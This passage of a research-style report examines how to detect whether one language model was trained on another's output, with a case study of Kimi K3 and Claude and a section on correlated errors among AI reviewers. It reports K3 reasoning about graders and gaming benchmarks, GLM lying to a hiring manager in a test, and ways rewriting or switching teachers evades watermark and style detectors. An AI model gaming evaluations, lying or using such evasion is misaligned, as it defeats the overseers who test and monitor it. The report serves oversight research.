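In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) developed a more sensitive test. They take a small model that has never seen marked text and calculate its gradient on B's answers, which is the direction of weight change that would make those answers more probable. They also calculate its gradient on answers that the teacher writes with the real key and with each of 999 decoy keys. Most of each gradient reflects the subject and format of the answers, so they remove the 100 directions in which ordinary models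 vary most. They then measure how closely the remaining gradient for B's answers aligns with the one for each key, and rank the real key among the decoys, just as Zhu and colleagues' weight test ranks the real model among shuffled copies. If B has never learned from text marked with the real key, that key has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. The false-alarm rate therefore doesn't depend on finding a suitable pool of unrelated models, which is a great advantage over tests of style or values.

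Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 student models with 24 architectures on watermarked mathematics answers. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, their test detected 79% of the students with the easiest version of the watermark and 45% with the hardest, which depends on a longer run of tokens. The older detector found 29% and 1.3%, respectively. Most of the students the new test missed had learned little mathematics. At the same false-alarm rate, a positive result with the easiest watermark has a likelihood ratio of about 790, far higher than SCOUT's trials can support.

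A negative result means much less. With the hardest watermark and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training answers were marked. It also works only on the kind of task that the student learned from the teacher. In one group of students, it detected 83% when it used questions from the same mathematics collection, 10% when it used simpler school problems and 1% when it used general chat. An investigator who doesn't know what B's developer asked A for would have to test several subjects and correct for the number of attempts.

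Planted marks can't help with text that a company collected before the marks existed. Chang and colleagues note that Anthropic watermarks the text of Claude models released since August 2026, so this kind of test can't reveal students of earlier Claude models. The test also needs the secret key, so outsiders would have to rely on the developer making the accusation or on an independent expert who has been given the key.

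### Further training and rewriting

Reinforcement learning seems to do little damage to either kind of evidence. SCOUT still recognised R1's style afterwards, and Chang and colleagues' test still detected at least 93% of the students at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Further supervised fine-tuning is much more damaging. After Chang and colleagues fine-tuned marked students on unmarked reasoning text, their test did no better than chance. With the hardest watermark, a test that used the students' weights and their original training answers still detected 95%, so the mark remained in the models but was no longer visible in their output.

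Fine-tuning on a different teacher's answers can also make a style test identify the wrong model. The SCOUT researchers trained each of 18 students on 800 answers from a second teacher, repeating this with two alternative teachers for a total of 36 cases. After 200 of the 800 answers, SCOUT identified the second teacher in every case. In a similar experiment with 1,000 answers, the researchers then removed the second teacher from the pool to see whether SCOUT would identify the first. It did in 6 of 18 cases, the number expected from guessing among three candidates.

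A company could hide which model it trained on by switching to a second teacher. This may make its own model less accurate, since students that switched to a weaker teacher typically lost 10 to 14 percentage points on mathematics tests. But students that switched to a stronger teacher gained about 14 points, so a developer with two good teachers can conceal the first without losing accuracy. Ordinary development could also hide the source unintentionally.

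Unusual instructions to the teacher can also disguise its style. Rawat and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 for mathematics answers in a special format that changes how it writes, then trained four students on those answers. DistillDetect identified the teacher for only two of them. It identified the teacher for three when every candidate was shown a few of the student's answers as examples, so that it would imitate the student's format. Rawat and colleagues leave open what happens when one model writes the answers and another rewrites them, in which case the test might name either model or neither.

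### Missing teachers, siblings and public datasets

SCOUT can identify only a model that the investigator includes as a candidate. If the real teacher is missing, SCOUT should abstain, and in the controlled trials it always did. But the three candidates left in those trials came from different developers and had quite different styles. The trials didn't test what happens when the investigator leaves out the real teacher but includes one of its other students. SCOUT may well accept that student, because it and the model under investigation learned the same habits from the same source.

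A separate SCOUT experiment shows that close relatives can make the real teacher much harder to identify, even when it is among the candidates. The experiment tested seven models trained on R1's text. With the usual ten candidates, SCOUT named R1 for all seven. When the other six R1 students were added to each model's candidates, SCOUT named R1 for only one. Every other method that used only the models' output did equally badly. DistillDetect, given the right checkpoint, still identified R1 for six of the seven. A sensible response is to report a family of models as the source instead of a single model. If B's style matches R1 and several of R1's students, the investigator can say that R1's text probably reached B, but not through which model.

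That text may also have reached B through a public dataset, as happened with some of the public series in the SCOUT study. For example, the Allen Institute trained OLMo 2 on an open collection that includes answers from GPT-4o, and OLMo 2's grammar moved closer to GPT-4o's. Watermarks don't show how the text reached B either, since marked answers stay marked when somebody posts them online. These tests can show whose text B learned from, but an investigator would need other evidence, such as account records, to show that B's developer collected it in breach of A's terms.

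### Style and values in the same students

None of these five studies measured its students' values, so they can't show whether a student that writes like its teacher also shares the teacher's priorities. The results so far suggest that style is usually easier to detect than values. DistillDetect recognised a teacher from a few dozen answers. Liu and colleagues passed on political leanings through ordinary tasks, but these leanings were so faint that recognising them in one model would take hundreds of values. However, the two results come from different students, teachers and tests.

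Values might also last longer than style in some situations. In Tang and Yen's experiments, the original teacher's influence on its students survived rewriting by other models. Rewriting changes the sentence patterns that SCOUT counts, and Chang and colleagues found that it hides a watermark from tests that use only the student's output. Subliminal learning can also pass a preference to a student without leaving an obvious trace in the text. If a value fingerprint survives changes that remove the style, it would be useful in the cases where the stronger tests fail.

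To find out, researchers could run both SCOUT and a long value test on the same set of students with known teachers, immediately after distillation and again after rewriting, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on a second teacher. Comparing the two results for each student would also show how often the two kinds of match occur together. If they usually do, finding the second match after the first adds little to the case against B's developer.

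## Weighing the evidence in one case: Kimi K3 and Claude

A dispute in July 2026 involved nearly every kind of evidence described so far. The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 on July 16 (Willison, 2026, *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark*). K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and The Information reported that it topped a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Users soon noticed that K3 sometimes introduced itself as Claude. On July 22, White House AI adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to build K3, according to The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026). Moonshot denies this.

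People arguing about the case often run three claims together:

- Moonshot collected a large number of Claude's answers.
- Moonshot trained K3 on them.
- That training accounts for K3's high performance.

Evidence that Moonshot collected Claude's answers doesn't by itself show that it used them to train K3, and evidence that it used them doesn't by itself show that it gained much from them.

### Records of access

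Anthropic published its main evidence, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), five months before K3 appeared. It accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 3.4 million of these to Moonshot, which it said had used hundreds of accounts. The requests concentrated on programming, data analysis, computer vision and the use of software tools, and later ones were designed to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Anthropic said the requests' metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

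If that is accurate, it is strong evidence that Moonshot collected Claude's answers, and no test of the finished model could provide evidence of this kind. But Anthropic published its conclusions without the metadata, so outsiders have to trust Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot and uses the episode to argue for export controls. The records can't show what Moonshot did with the answers.

US officials have made more specific claims but published less evidence for them. Kratsios said Moonshot had built a special platform to distill American models on a large scale. In a September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI said Moonshot had used Fable 5 data to train K3 and GPT-4o data to train the earlier Kimi K2. Their account of Moonshot lists the models it allegedly distilled and the skills it wanted, but includes no records or tests. The advisory also appears to contain an error about another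 company. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a set of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but two of those models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may well have good intelligence, but the apparent error is a reason not to rely on the advisory alone to determine which model was trained on which.

OpenAI made its own accusation on September 30. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort to extract the private reasoning that its models write before they answer. Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, reports 16,000 extraction requests from 4,000 accounts. OpenAI linked a core group of the accounts to Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no hard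 evidence for the link. Research from August, reported in The Stack's *Stolen valor*, also suggested that Moonshot may have obtained the hidden reasoning of American models.

OpenAI's accusation makes it more plausible that Moonshot distils competitors' models in general. It adds little evidence that Moonshot trained K3 on Claude, because it concerns OpenAI's models and because the earliest activity OpenAI saw was in the first week of July, at most about two weeks before Moonshot announced K3.

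The four accusers' statements also shouldn't be counted as independent evidence. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies and the authorities, so the White House and the three agencies may be relying partly on Anthropic's records. An investigator should give their statements extra weight only for information they got from other sources.

### What the dates allow

Moonshot would have had less than three weeks of ordinary access to Fable 5 before it announced K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9. According to an October analysis in Lawfare, the Commerce Department made the company withdraw its two most advanced models on June 12, and they returned on July 1.

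That is almost certainly too late to have influenced the pretraining of such a large model, but not too late for a final round of fine-tuning. A company that already has a collection system can switch targets quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. So the dates don't rule out that Moonshot trained K3 on Claude, but they make it more plausible that K3 learned from older Claude models, which had been available for much longer, than that it learned mainly from Fable 5.

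### What K3 calls itself

The evidence that attracted the most attention was K3's identity claims, meaning its answers about its own name or maker. On July 17, a team studying the characters that models adopt asked K3 who it was ten times, with no system prompt. It answered Kimi six times and Claude four times. In a test by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, K3 identified itself as Claude in 7 of 48 answers. *On Kimi K3*, by thezvi, quotes a user who estimated one in ten. These figures are compatible because a result of 4 in 10 fits any true rate from about 17% to 69%, and because the rate depends on how the question is worded. Most of Greenblatt's cases came from a single phrasing.

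When the first team repeated its test on July 20, K3 called itself Kimi every time, and it never claimed to be Claude in 40 answers under four conditions. The researchers suspect that Moonshot had changed something on its servers, and a hidden instruction would be enough to change the answers. An investigator should therefore save a model's answers about its identity, with their dates. Running the model's published weights avoids the problem, since the developer can't add anything to the prompt.

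Many assistants sometimes misname themselves, but not as often as K3 does. *Who do LLMs self identify as* surveyed 190 models, asking each one eight short questions, such as "Who are you?", in eight languages, five times each. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once in their 320 answers. However, even a model that misnamed itself only 1% of the time, independently in each answer, would have a 96% chance of doing so at least once. The median model gave a wrong name in less than 1% of its answers.

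Models also differ in how consistently they give the same wrong name. Perceptron Mk1 misnamed itself 88% of the time, using more than a dozen names. When the earlier Kimi models K2, K2-0905 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude in about 95% to 100% of cases, which is harder to explain as general confusion. The Allen Institute's OLMo assistants are similarly consistent in calling themselves ChatGPT, and at least one generation of them was trained on a public dataset that includes GPT-4o's answers.

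The habit is older than Fable 5. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a survey from March 2026, found that Kimi K2.5 claimed another identity 39% of the time. K3 may have acquired the habit from data that Moonshot used for its earlier models, so it is not evidence for the specific accusation about Fable 5. The habit also doesn't fit neatly with the agencies' account, which names GPT-4o as a source for K2, even though K2 calls itself Claude. Both could be true, since the agencies also allege that Moonshot distilled several Claude models, so the name a model gives may not reveal every model it was trained on.

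Claude also gets its own name wrong. Asked in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified itself as ChatGPT in reply to one prompt and as DeepSeek in reply to another. Claude models have also called themselves Alibaba's Qwen in Chinese and DeepSeek-V3 in Russian. Chinese text written by an assistant is often DeepSeek's or Qwen's, so a model trained on a lot of it is likely to use those names. This is a simpler explanation than distillation, though some commentators take the answers as proof that Anthropic distils Chinese models. Training text explains K3's answer less well, because K3 called itself Claude in English, and English web text would be more likely to lead a model to call itself ChatGPT.

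### How a model can pick up a name nobody taught it

Another team's experiment shows that a small amount of training can change what a model calls itself. For 1,000 everyday requests, the researchers collected answers from people and from six assistants, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They removed every example that mentioned AI or the name of a model or company. They then fine-tuned other models on each set of answers and asked these models 22 questions about their identity, eight times each.

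The OLMo-3-32B base model called itself Claude in 4.0% of its answers before any fine-tuning, in 2.8% after training on the human answers, and in 52.8% after training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers. GPT-4o's answers had a similar effect. OLMo called itself GPT in 70.5% of its answers after training on them, compared with 45.5% after training on the human answers. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and the newer GPT-5.5 changed what OLMo called itself very little.

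The researchers think pretraining causes the effect. OLMo 3's pretraining text mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times and includes conversations in which Claude is named as the speaker. A base model can learn from such text to associate Claude's writing style with the name Claude. When fine-tuning then teaches the model to write in that style, it therefore identifies itself as Claude. Two other results support this explanation. The effect was larger in base models with more recent pretraining text, which probably contains more AI-written text, and it was absent in Pythia, whose pretraining text predates ChatGPT. When the researchers had Sonnet 4's answers rewritten in crude "caveman" English, nearly all the effect disappeared in two of the three assistants tested. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, 28 of the original 66 percentage points remained, so the content of the answers sometimes matters too.

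Removing the names doesn't remove the claims, which answers a common defence of Moonshot. The defence holds that if the company had distilled Claude, it would have replaced "Claude" with "Kimi" throughout the data, so the leftover claims must have come from the web. Still, only 1,000 answers were needed to produce the claims, and anyone can find that many in a public dataset. K3's claims therefore suggest that text by Claude, or text much like it, entered its training somewhere, but they can't show how much there was or who collected it.

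The experiment also suggests that a model can be trained on another without claiming to be that model. The effect varied much more among finished assistants than among base models, and Nvidia's Nemotron assistants hardly changed, probably because their developers had trained them thoroughly to give their own names. The researchers ran each condition only once, so small differences between models may be noise, but OLMo's change from 2.8% to 52.8% is far too large to be noise.

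The same team tested whether a model that learns to call itself Claude also adopts Claude's values. A large Qwen assistant claimed to be Claude 40.3% of the time after training on Sonnet 4's answers, compared with 4.0% after training on human answers. The researchers then asked the Sonnet-trained model 20 sensitive questions about China, five times each. In all five answers about Taiwan, it still described the island as an inalienable part of China, whereas Sonnet 4 called its status complex and contested. A model can therefore learn to claim to be Claude while keeping quite different political positions, at least after training on 1,000 answers unrelated to politics.

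### Greenblatt's probes

Greenblatt's tests included controls that casual users had left out. Greenblatt asked a Qwen model and a GPT model the same questions as K3, and neither claimed to be Claude in any of its 48 answers, while K3 did so 7 times. If all the answers were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 80 such comparisons. The difference is less certain than that because one phrasing produced most of K3's claims, so the answers aren't quite independent.

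Another probe used a prefill, in which the tester writes the beginning of the model's answer and the model continues it. K3 continued with Claude's dated identifiers, such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101, which programmers use to select a particular version of the model. Claude models don't use their own current identifiers when describing themselves, so K3 is unlikely to have learned the identifiers by copying Claude's conversations. The result is what one might expect if Moonshot had trained K3 on records labelled with the name of the model that produced them, as logs from a programming interface usually are.

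The identifiers also appear in public documentation and code, so K3 could have learned them in pretraining. Commentators on Greenblatt's results reply that K3 did this only with Claude's identifiers, even though other companies' identifiers are just as public. This makes the identifiers better evidence than the name alone. But labelled logs can reach a developer in several ways. The US agencies describe a grey market of resellers who give Chinese customers access to American models, and collections of Claude's reasoning circulate online with no clear source. The identifier's date, November 2025, also points to Claude Opus 4.5 rather than Fable 5.

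Greenblatt read K3's private reasoning and found that when K3 considered which makers to avoid naming, it mentioned OpenAI three times as often as Anthropic. Moonshot may have trained K3 specifically not to call itself ChatGPT, a mistake earlier Chinese models were notorious for. If so, Claude would be the name left after Moonshot suppressed the more common one, and K3's preference for it would be weaker evidence about its teacher.

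### Values and safety behaviour

The team that saw K3 call itself Claude on July 17 also tested whether it behaved like Claude. They compared seven models, including K3, Z.ai's GLM 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. They reasoned that if a model had learned Claude as a separate character, adding "You are Claude" to its system prompt should bring out that character's behaviour.

One test tempted the models to lie. In one of its five scenarios, a hiring manager asks whether the model has finished summarising a long document, which it never received, and promises to hire only candidates who say yes. K3 lied in 1% of 120 trials with an empty system prompt, and also in 1% when told that it was Claude. GLM lied in 63% to 69% of trials with an empty prompt, but in 22% when told that it was Claude.

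Other prompts also made GLM lie less, which suggests that its change did not come from a hidden Claude persona. A prompt containing only the date reduced GLM's lying to 43%, and telling it that it was ChatGPT, GLM or simply a helpful assistant reduced it to between 20% and 40%. Any sign that it was working as an assistant seems to have made GLM more honest. The name had more effect on questions about subjects that China censors, where telling GLM that it was Claude raised its share of uncensored answers from 17% to 85%. Much of this effect was not specific to Claude either, since telling GLM that its developer was a Western company had nearly the same effect.

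K3 showed no second character. It accepted the name Claude in only five of ten runs, which is fewer than one would expect from a model that calls itself Claude unprompted. Its behaviour also hardly changed. The researchers conclude that any Claude material in its training had merged into K3's single default character.

That default character is close to Claude's on these tests. K3 and Sonnet 4.6 both almost never lied, and their scores showed no statistically significant difference on seven of eight personality scales. But GPT-5.2 almost never lied either, and GLM matched Sonnet's personality scores nearly as well as K3 did. Because unrelated assistants are already so alike, we would expect this much similarity to Claude from any model carefully trained to be honest.

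The models that behave like Claude are also not consistently the ones accused of distilling it. The US agencies accuse Z.ai and Alibaba of distilling Claude too, but Z.ai's GLM lied in about two thirds of the trials, and Alibaba's Qwen also lied more readily than K3. GPT-5.2, which nobody in this dispute accuses of copying Claude, has the profile that supposedly connects K3 with Claude. Seven models are too few to estimate a likelihood ratio, but nothing in these results suggests that honesty under temptation indicates training on Claude.

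K3's political values might have been more informative, because Chinese and American assistants differ sharply on them. But the team couldn't measure them properly through Moonshot's interface, because a filter rejected 40 of the 48 requests on sensitive subjects before they reached the model. The remaining eight concerned Xinjiang, and K3 gave the official Chinese position every time. This isn't good evidence against distillation, because even a student that had absorbed many of Claude's values might give those answers if its developer later trained it to.

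One reported match is much more distinctive. The researcher Jan Betley, whom thezvi quotes, found that K3, like Claude, gives a lower probability that an AI bubble will burst when the question is about investing in Anthropic. Moonshot had no reason to teach K3 to favour an American competitor, and a shared dataset of ordinary preferences wouldn't explain the bias. The match should be tested against a pool of unrelated models. But the bias may depend on K3's claims to be Claude, since a model that identifies as Claude might favour Anthropic as its own maker, however it learned that identity.

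### Wording

The team also counted expressions that distinguished Sonnet 4.6 from GPT-5.2 in the scenarios about lying. Sonnet often began an honest reply with a phrase such as "I want to be direct with you", which GPT-5.2 never used. These are the shares of each model's replies that contained each feature, with no identity assigned:

| Feature | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
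| Opening such as "direct with you" | 88% | 0% | 11% | 12% |
| "Genuinely" | 92% | 37% | 56% | 28% |
| "I appreciate" | 1% | 0% | 21% | 11% |
| Long dash | 0% | 92% | 95% | 54% |

K3's wording clearly differs from Sonnet's, and its punctuation matches GPT-5.2's. When told to be Claude, GLM used Sonnet's opening in 42% of its replies, but it also wrote "I appreciate" in 61%, far more often than Sonnet does. The researchers interpret this as a stereotype of Claude that GLM learned from its training data. K3's figures barely changed when it was given the same instruction.

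This counts against distillation, though not heavily. The team picked the features by hand and measured only one Claude model, Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.5 or Fable 5 may write differently, so a model trained on either might not sound like Sonnet 4.6. According to Anthropic, Moonshot mainly wanted programming and tool use, where Claude rarely has reason to promise that it will be direct. Moonshot could also have used Claude to grade K3's answers, which would leave less of Claude's wording in K3.

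Other observers disagree about whether K3's private reasoning resembles Claude's. Greenblatt found that K3 talks about values as Claude does but reasons privately more like OpenAI's models. A user quoted by thezvi thinks the private reasoning also follows Claude's, for instance by ending with decisions about formatting. A calibrated test such as SCOUT, with several Claude and GPT versions among the candidates, would be more useful than either impression.

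### Combining the clues

The investigator now has to estimate how probable it is that Moonshot deliberately trained K3 on a large quantity of Claude's answers. The rival explanation is that it didn't, and that any text by Claude reached K3 through web pages and ordinary public datasets. Nobody has measured how often each clue appears under these two explanations, so all the numbers in this calculation are illustrative:

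| Clue | If Moonshot distilled Claude | If it didn't | Ratio alone | Ratio given the rows above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often calls itself Claude | 40% | 10% | 4 | 4 |
| Gives Claude's dated identifiers | 30% | 6% | 5 | 2 |
| Favours Anthropic | 30% | 10% | 3 | 1.2 |
| Wording unlike Claude's | 50% | 90% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Safety profile like Claude's | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Multiplying the ratios as if the clues were independent gives 40. An investigator who started with a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, would end with odds of 10 to 1, or 91%.

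That is a mistake, because the top three clues overlap. Once K3 calls itself Claude, for whatever reason, it is more likely to produce Claude's identifiers and to favour Claude's maker. Suppose that among models that call themselves Claude, 60% of those distilled from Claude and 30% of the others give its identifiers. The identifiers then multiply the odds by 2 instead of 5. Suppose also that among models that do both, 60% of the distilled ones and 50% of the others favour Anthropic. That clue then multiplies the odds by only 1.2. The combined ratio falls from 40 to 6.4, and the investigator who started at 20% ends at 62%.

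The match in safety behaviour raises the result only from 57% to 62%. Even that increase may be too large, because a ratio of 1.2 is right only if models trained on Claude are somewhat more likely than other modern assistants to behave this way, and the comparison with GLM and Qwen provides no evidence that they are.

The records of access matter far more. Suppose the investigator is 90% confident that Moonshot collected Claude's answers on a large scale, and thinks there is an 80% chance that it would then have used them for K3. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that Moonshot trained K3 on a large quantity of Claude's answers even if it collected none itself, for example by buying them from a reseller. Before considering anything about the model, the probability of distillation is

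0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.74

Multiplying these odds by 6.4 raises the probability to 95%. Leaving out the safety match would lower it to 94%. If the investigator trusted Anthropic's records less and put the chance of collection at 50%, it would be 86%. Trust in those records therefore affects the probability much more than the safety match does.

The strength of the evidence also depends on which rival explanation is considered. If K3 learned from a public collection of Claude's logs, labelled with Claude's identifiers, this would explain its name, the identifiers and perhaps its bias towards Anthropic about as well as a secret campaign would. The combined likelihood ratio for the evidence from the model would then be around 1, and only the access records could help distinguish the two explanations. Those records favour a campaign, but a court would need to see them.

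On the present evidence, Moonshot probably trained K3 on a good deal of text written by Claude. The accusation that this text came from Fable 5 has much weaker support. The dates leave little time for it, the identifiers point to an older model, and earlier versions of Kimi also claimed to be Claude.

### Whether Claude explains K3's performance

Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers who objected to the White House's accusation pointed to the lack of evidence for distillation, and some also cited K3's technical innovations. Those innovations weaken the claim that K3 owes its performance to Claude, but they can't show that Moonshot didn't use Claude, because a company can design a better model and still train it on a competitor's answers.

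K3 ranked above Fable 5 at the top of Arena's coding leaderboard. Arena's head, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. It is hard to see how imitation alone could make a model better than the one it imitates. But a model can imitate first and then improve through reinforcement learning, so K3's lead on one leaderboard doesn't rule out a large contribution from Claude.

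K3's technical report describes a long process of this kind. According to *Kimi K3*, a set of notes on the release, Moonshot fine-tuned the model, used reinforcement learning to train nine expert versions for different subjects and levels of effort, and then distilled several teachers into one model. The teachers appear to be Moonshot's own experts, so the report's use of the word "distillation" is not an admission that Moonshot copied Claude.

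Claude's answers could still have had a large effect by making the later stages of training work better. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, explains that in reinforcement learning a model learns from the problems it manages to solve. Suppose a model can solve 5% of a set of hard programming problems, and fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions raises this to 20%. Reinforcement learning then starts with four times as many successes to learn from. Sceptics accept that distillation can help in this way, but think the quality and variety of the later training problems matter much more. Both sides could be right about different subjects, and the number of Claude's answers in the data wouldn't show how much they helped.

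The forecaster Gavin Leech, in a breakdown quoted by thezvi, attributes 15% of K3's unusually large benchmark gains to distillation from Claude. Only 3 of those 15 percentage points are for imitating Claude's output. The other 12 are for using leading models to grade synthetic data or to choose among K3's own answers. Leech attributes another 25% to optimising for benchmarks and 20% to cheating and exploiting flaws in the scoring. These figures are guesses, and if the stages strengthen one another, as CNAS argues, percentages that add up to 100 can't describe their contributions exactly.

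Some independent evidence suggests that K3 pays unusual attention to tests. The biology software company LatchBio examined 2,544 of K3's attempts at evaluation tasks. *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that K3 referred to how it was being evaluated in about 61% of them, compared with 28% for Claude Sonnet 5. K3 sometimes reasoned about a grader that didn't exist. This habit could have raised K3's scores without making it equally useful in ordinary work, and K3 is unlikely to have learned it from Claude alone.

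To measure Claude's contribution, someone would have to retrain K3 without Claude's answers and compare the two versions on the same tasks. Only Moonshot has the data to do that at full scale. Other researchers could run a smaller experiment with two copies of an open base model. They would fine-tune one on Claude's solutions and the other on solutions written by people, then give both the same reinforcement learning.

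## What shared values and origins mean for AI oversight

Developers use language models to check other models because people can't read everything that models write. Models grade benchmark answers, filter training text, score answers during reinforcement learning and monitor assistants in use. If B was trained on A's answers and then reviews A's work, it may overlook the same faults A did, or give A higher marks than an unrelated reviewer would. These problems need separate tests, because a reviewer that doesn't favour A can still overlook the same faults.

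### When a second reviewer helps

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of the faults in a set of documents. If their misses are independent, 1% of the faults get past both. If they always miss the same faults, 10% get past both, and the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed.

Error correlation measures where a pair falls between these extremes. It is the degree to which two models are wrong on the same items, beyond what their accuracy predicts. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the share of faults that both reviewers miss:

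both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the reviewers' miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both miss rates are 10% and the correlation is 0.25, the share of faults that both reviewers miss is 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.09, or 3.25%. With independent errors it would be 1%, so even this modest correlation more than triples the number of faults that get past both. The second reviewer catches 67.5% of the first one's misses instead of 90%.

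A less accurate second reviewer with independent errors can be as useful as a more accurate one whose errors correlate with the first reviewer's. If the first reviewer misses 10% of faults and the second independently misses 30%, the pair would miss 3%.

Errors can also correlate without any common origin. Suppose a quarter of the faults are hard to spot. Two unrelated reviewers catch all the easy faults, and each misses 40% of the hard ones, independently of the other. Each then misses 10% of all faults, and both miss the same 4%, so their errors have a correlation of 0.33. Replacing one of them with another unrelated model of similar ability wouldn't help, because the correlation comes from some faults being harder to spot than others.

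### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the three wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

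Random choice is too low a baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so the differences between pairs of models are more informative. On Helm, having the same developer raised a pair's agreement on wrong answers by only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered much more. The regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies would agree on 60% of their shared errors, rising to about 74% if both were one standard deviation more accurate. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer added about 7 points and a shared architecture about 8.

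Writer's Palmyra X V3 and Google's text-unicorn appear to share a lineage. They gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Bruckner found that a later Palmyra model's one-word answers were almost indistinguishable from a Qwen model's. Shared mistakes may therefore be useful evidence of origin as well as a problem when one model reviews another.

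Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two very accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. For questions with K options, chance agreement is

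a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (K − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer. If both averages are 0.7 and there are four options, chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.03, or 0.52. An observed agreement of 0.76 would give a CAPA of 0.24/0.48, or 0.5. Zero means that the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models were more similar. CAPA assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, which could inflate similarity scores. But similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Shared post-training data could explain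 this, though the study didn't test it.

In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) account more directly for question difficulty and tempting wrong answers. For each pair of models, they use the other models' answers to estimate how hard each question is and how attractive each wrong option is. They then look for joint failures beyond what those estimates predict, giving the most weight to easy questions, where two competent models have little reason to fail together. They found significant dependence among 18 models from six families. A judge's tendency to approve a model's wrong answers correlated at about 0.5 with the judge's dependence on that model.

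Adding more reviewers helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation between two models was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

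effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The nine-model panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. If the models had voted independently with the same individual accuracy, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Some of these errors are debatable, since people also disagreed about many of the sentences. But on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 independent votes. On a different task, choosing the better of two answers, they were worth 2.0. Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors more correlated.

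### Different families, similar blind spots

Choosing reviewers from different companies would have done little to reduce shared errors in Kohli's panel. Models from the same family had an average error correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different families. The most correlated pairs were Claude with Gemini, GPT-4o with Claude, and Mistral with DeepSeek.

Gorbett and colleagues examined the question more thoroughly, using 15 open models from five families. They gave each model true and false statements from five datasets and judged its verdict in two ways. One was its own yes-or-no answer. The other was a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell truth from falsehood using the model's internal activity. They compared families using the probes, with these results for one type of probe:

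| Pair of models | Error correlation | False statements that both accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |

With another type of probe, pairs from different families had a lower correlation than pairs from the same family (0.35 versus 0.42), but the share of false statements that both members accepted was slightly higher (8.9% versus 8.4%). That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether its members shared a family.

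Correlation between two reviewers accounts for only about half of the faults they both miss, and the rest come from their individual error rates. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share they both miss from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving one reviewer's miss rate instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces that share to 2.9%.

Model diversity may still be useful despite these results. Family name is a crude guide to ancestry, since models from different families may have been trained on the same model's outputs. The models in the study also judged fixed statements. In practice, one model often reviews text that another has written, which might make their errors more correlated.

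### Judges that favour their relatives

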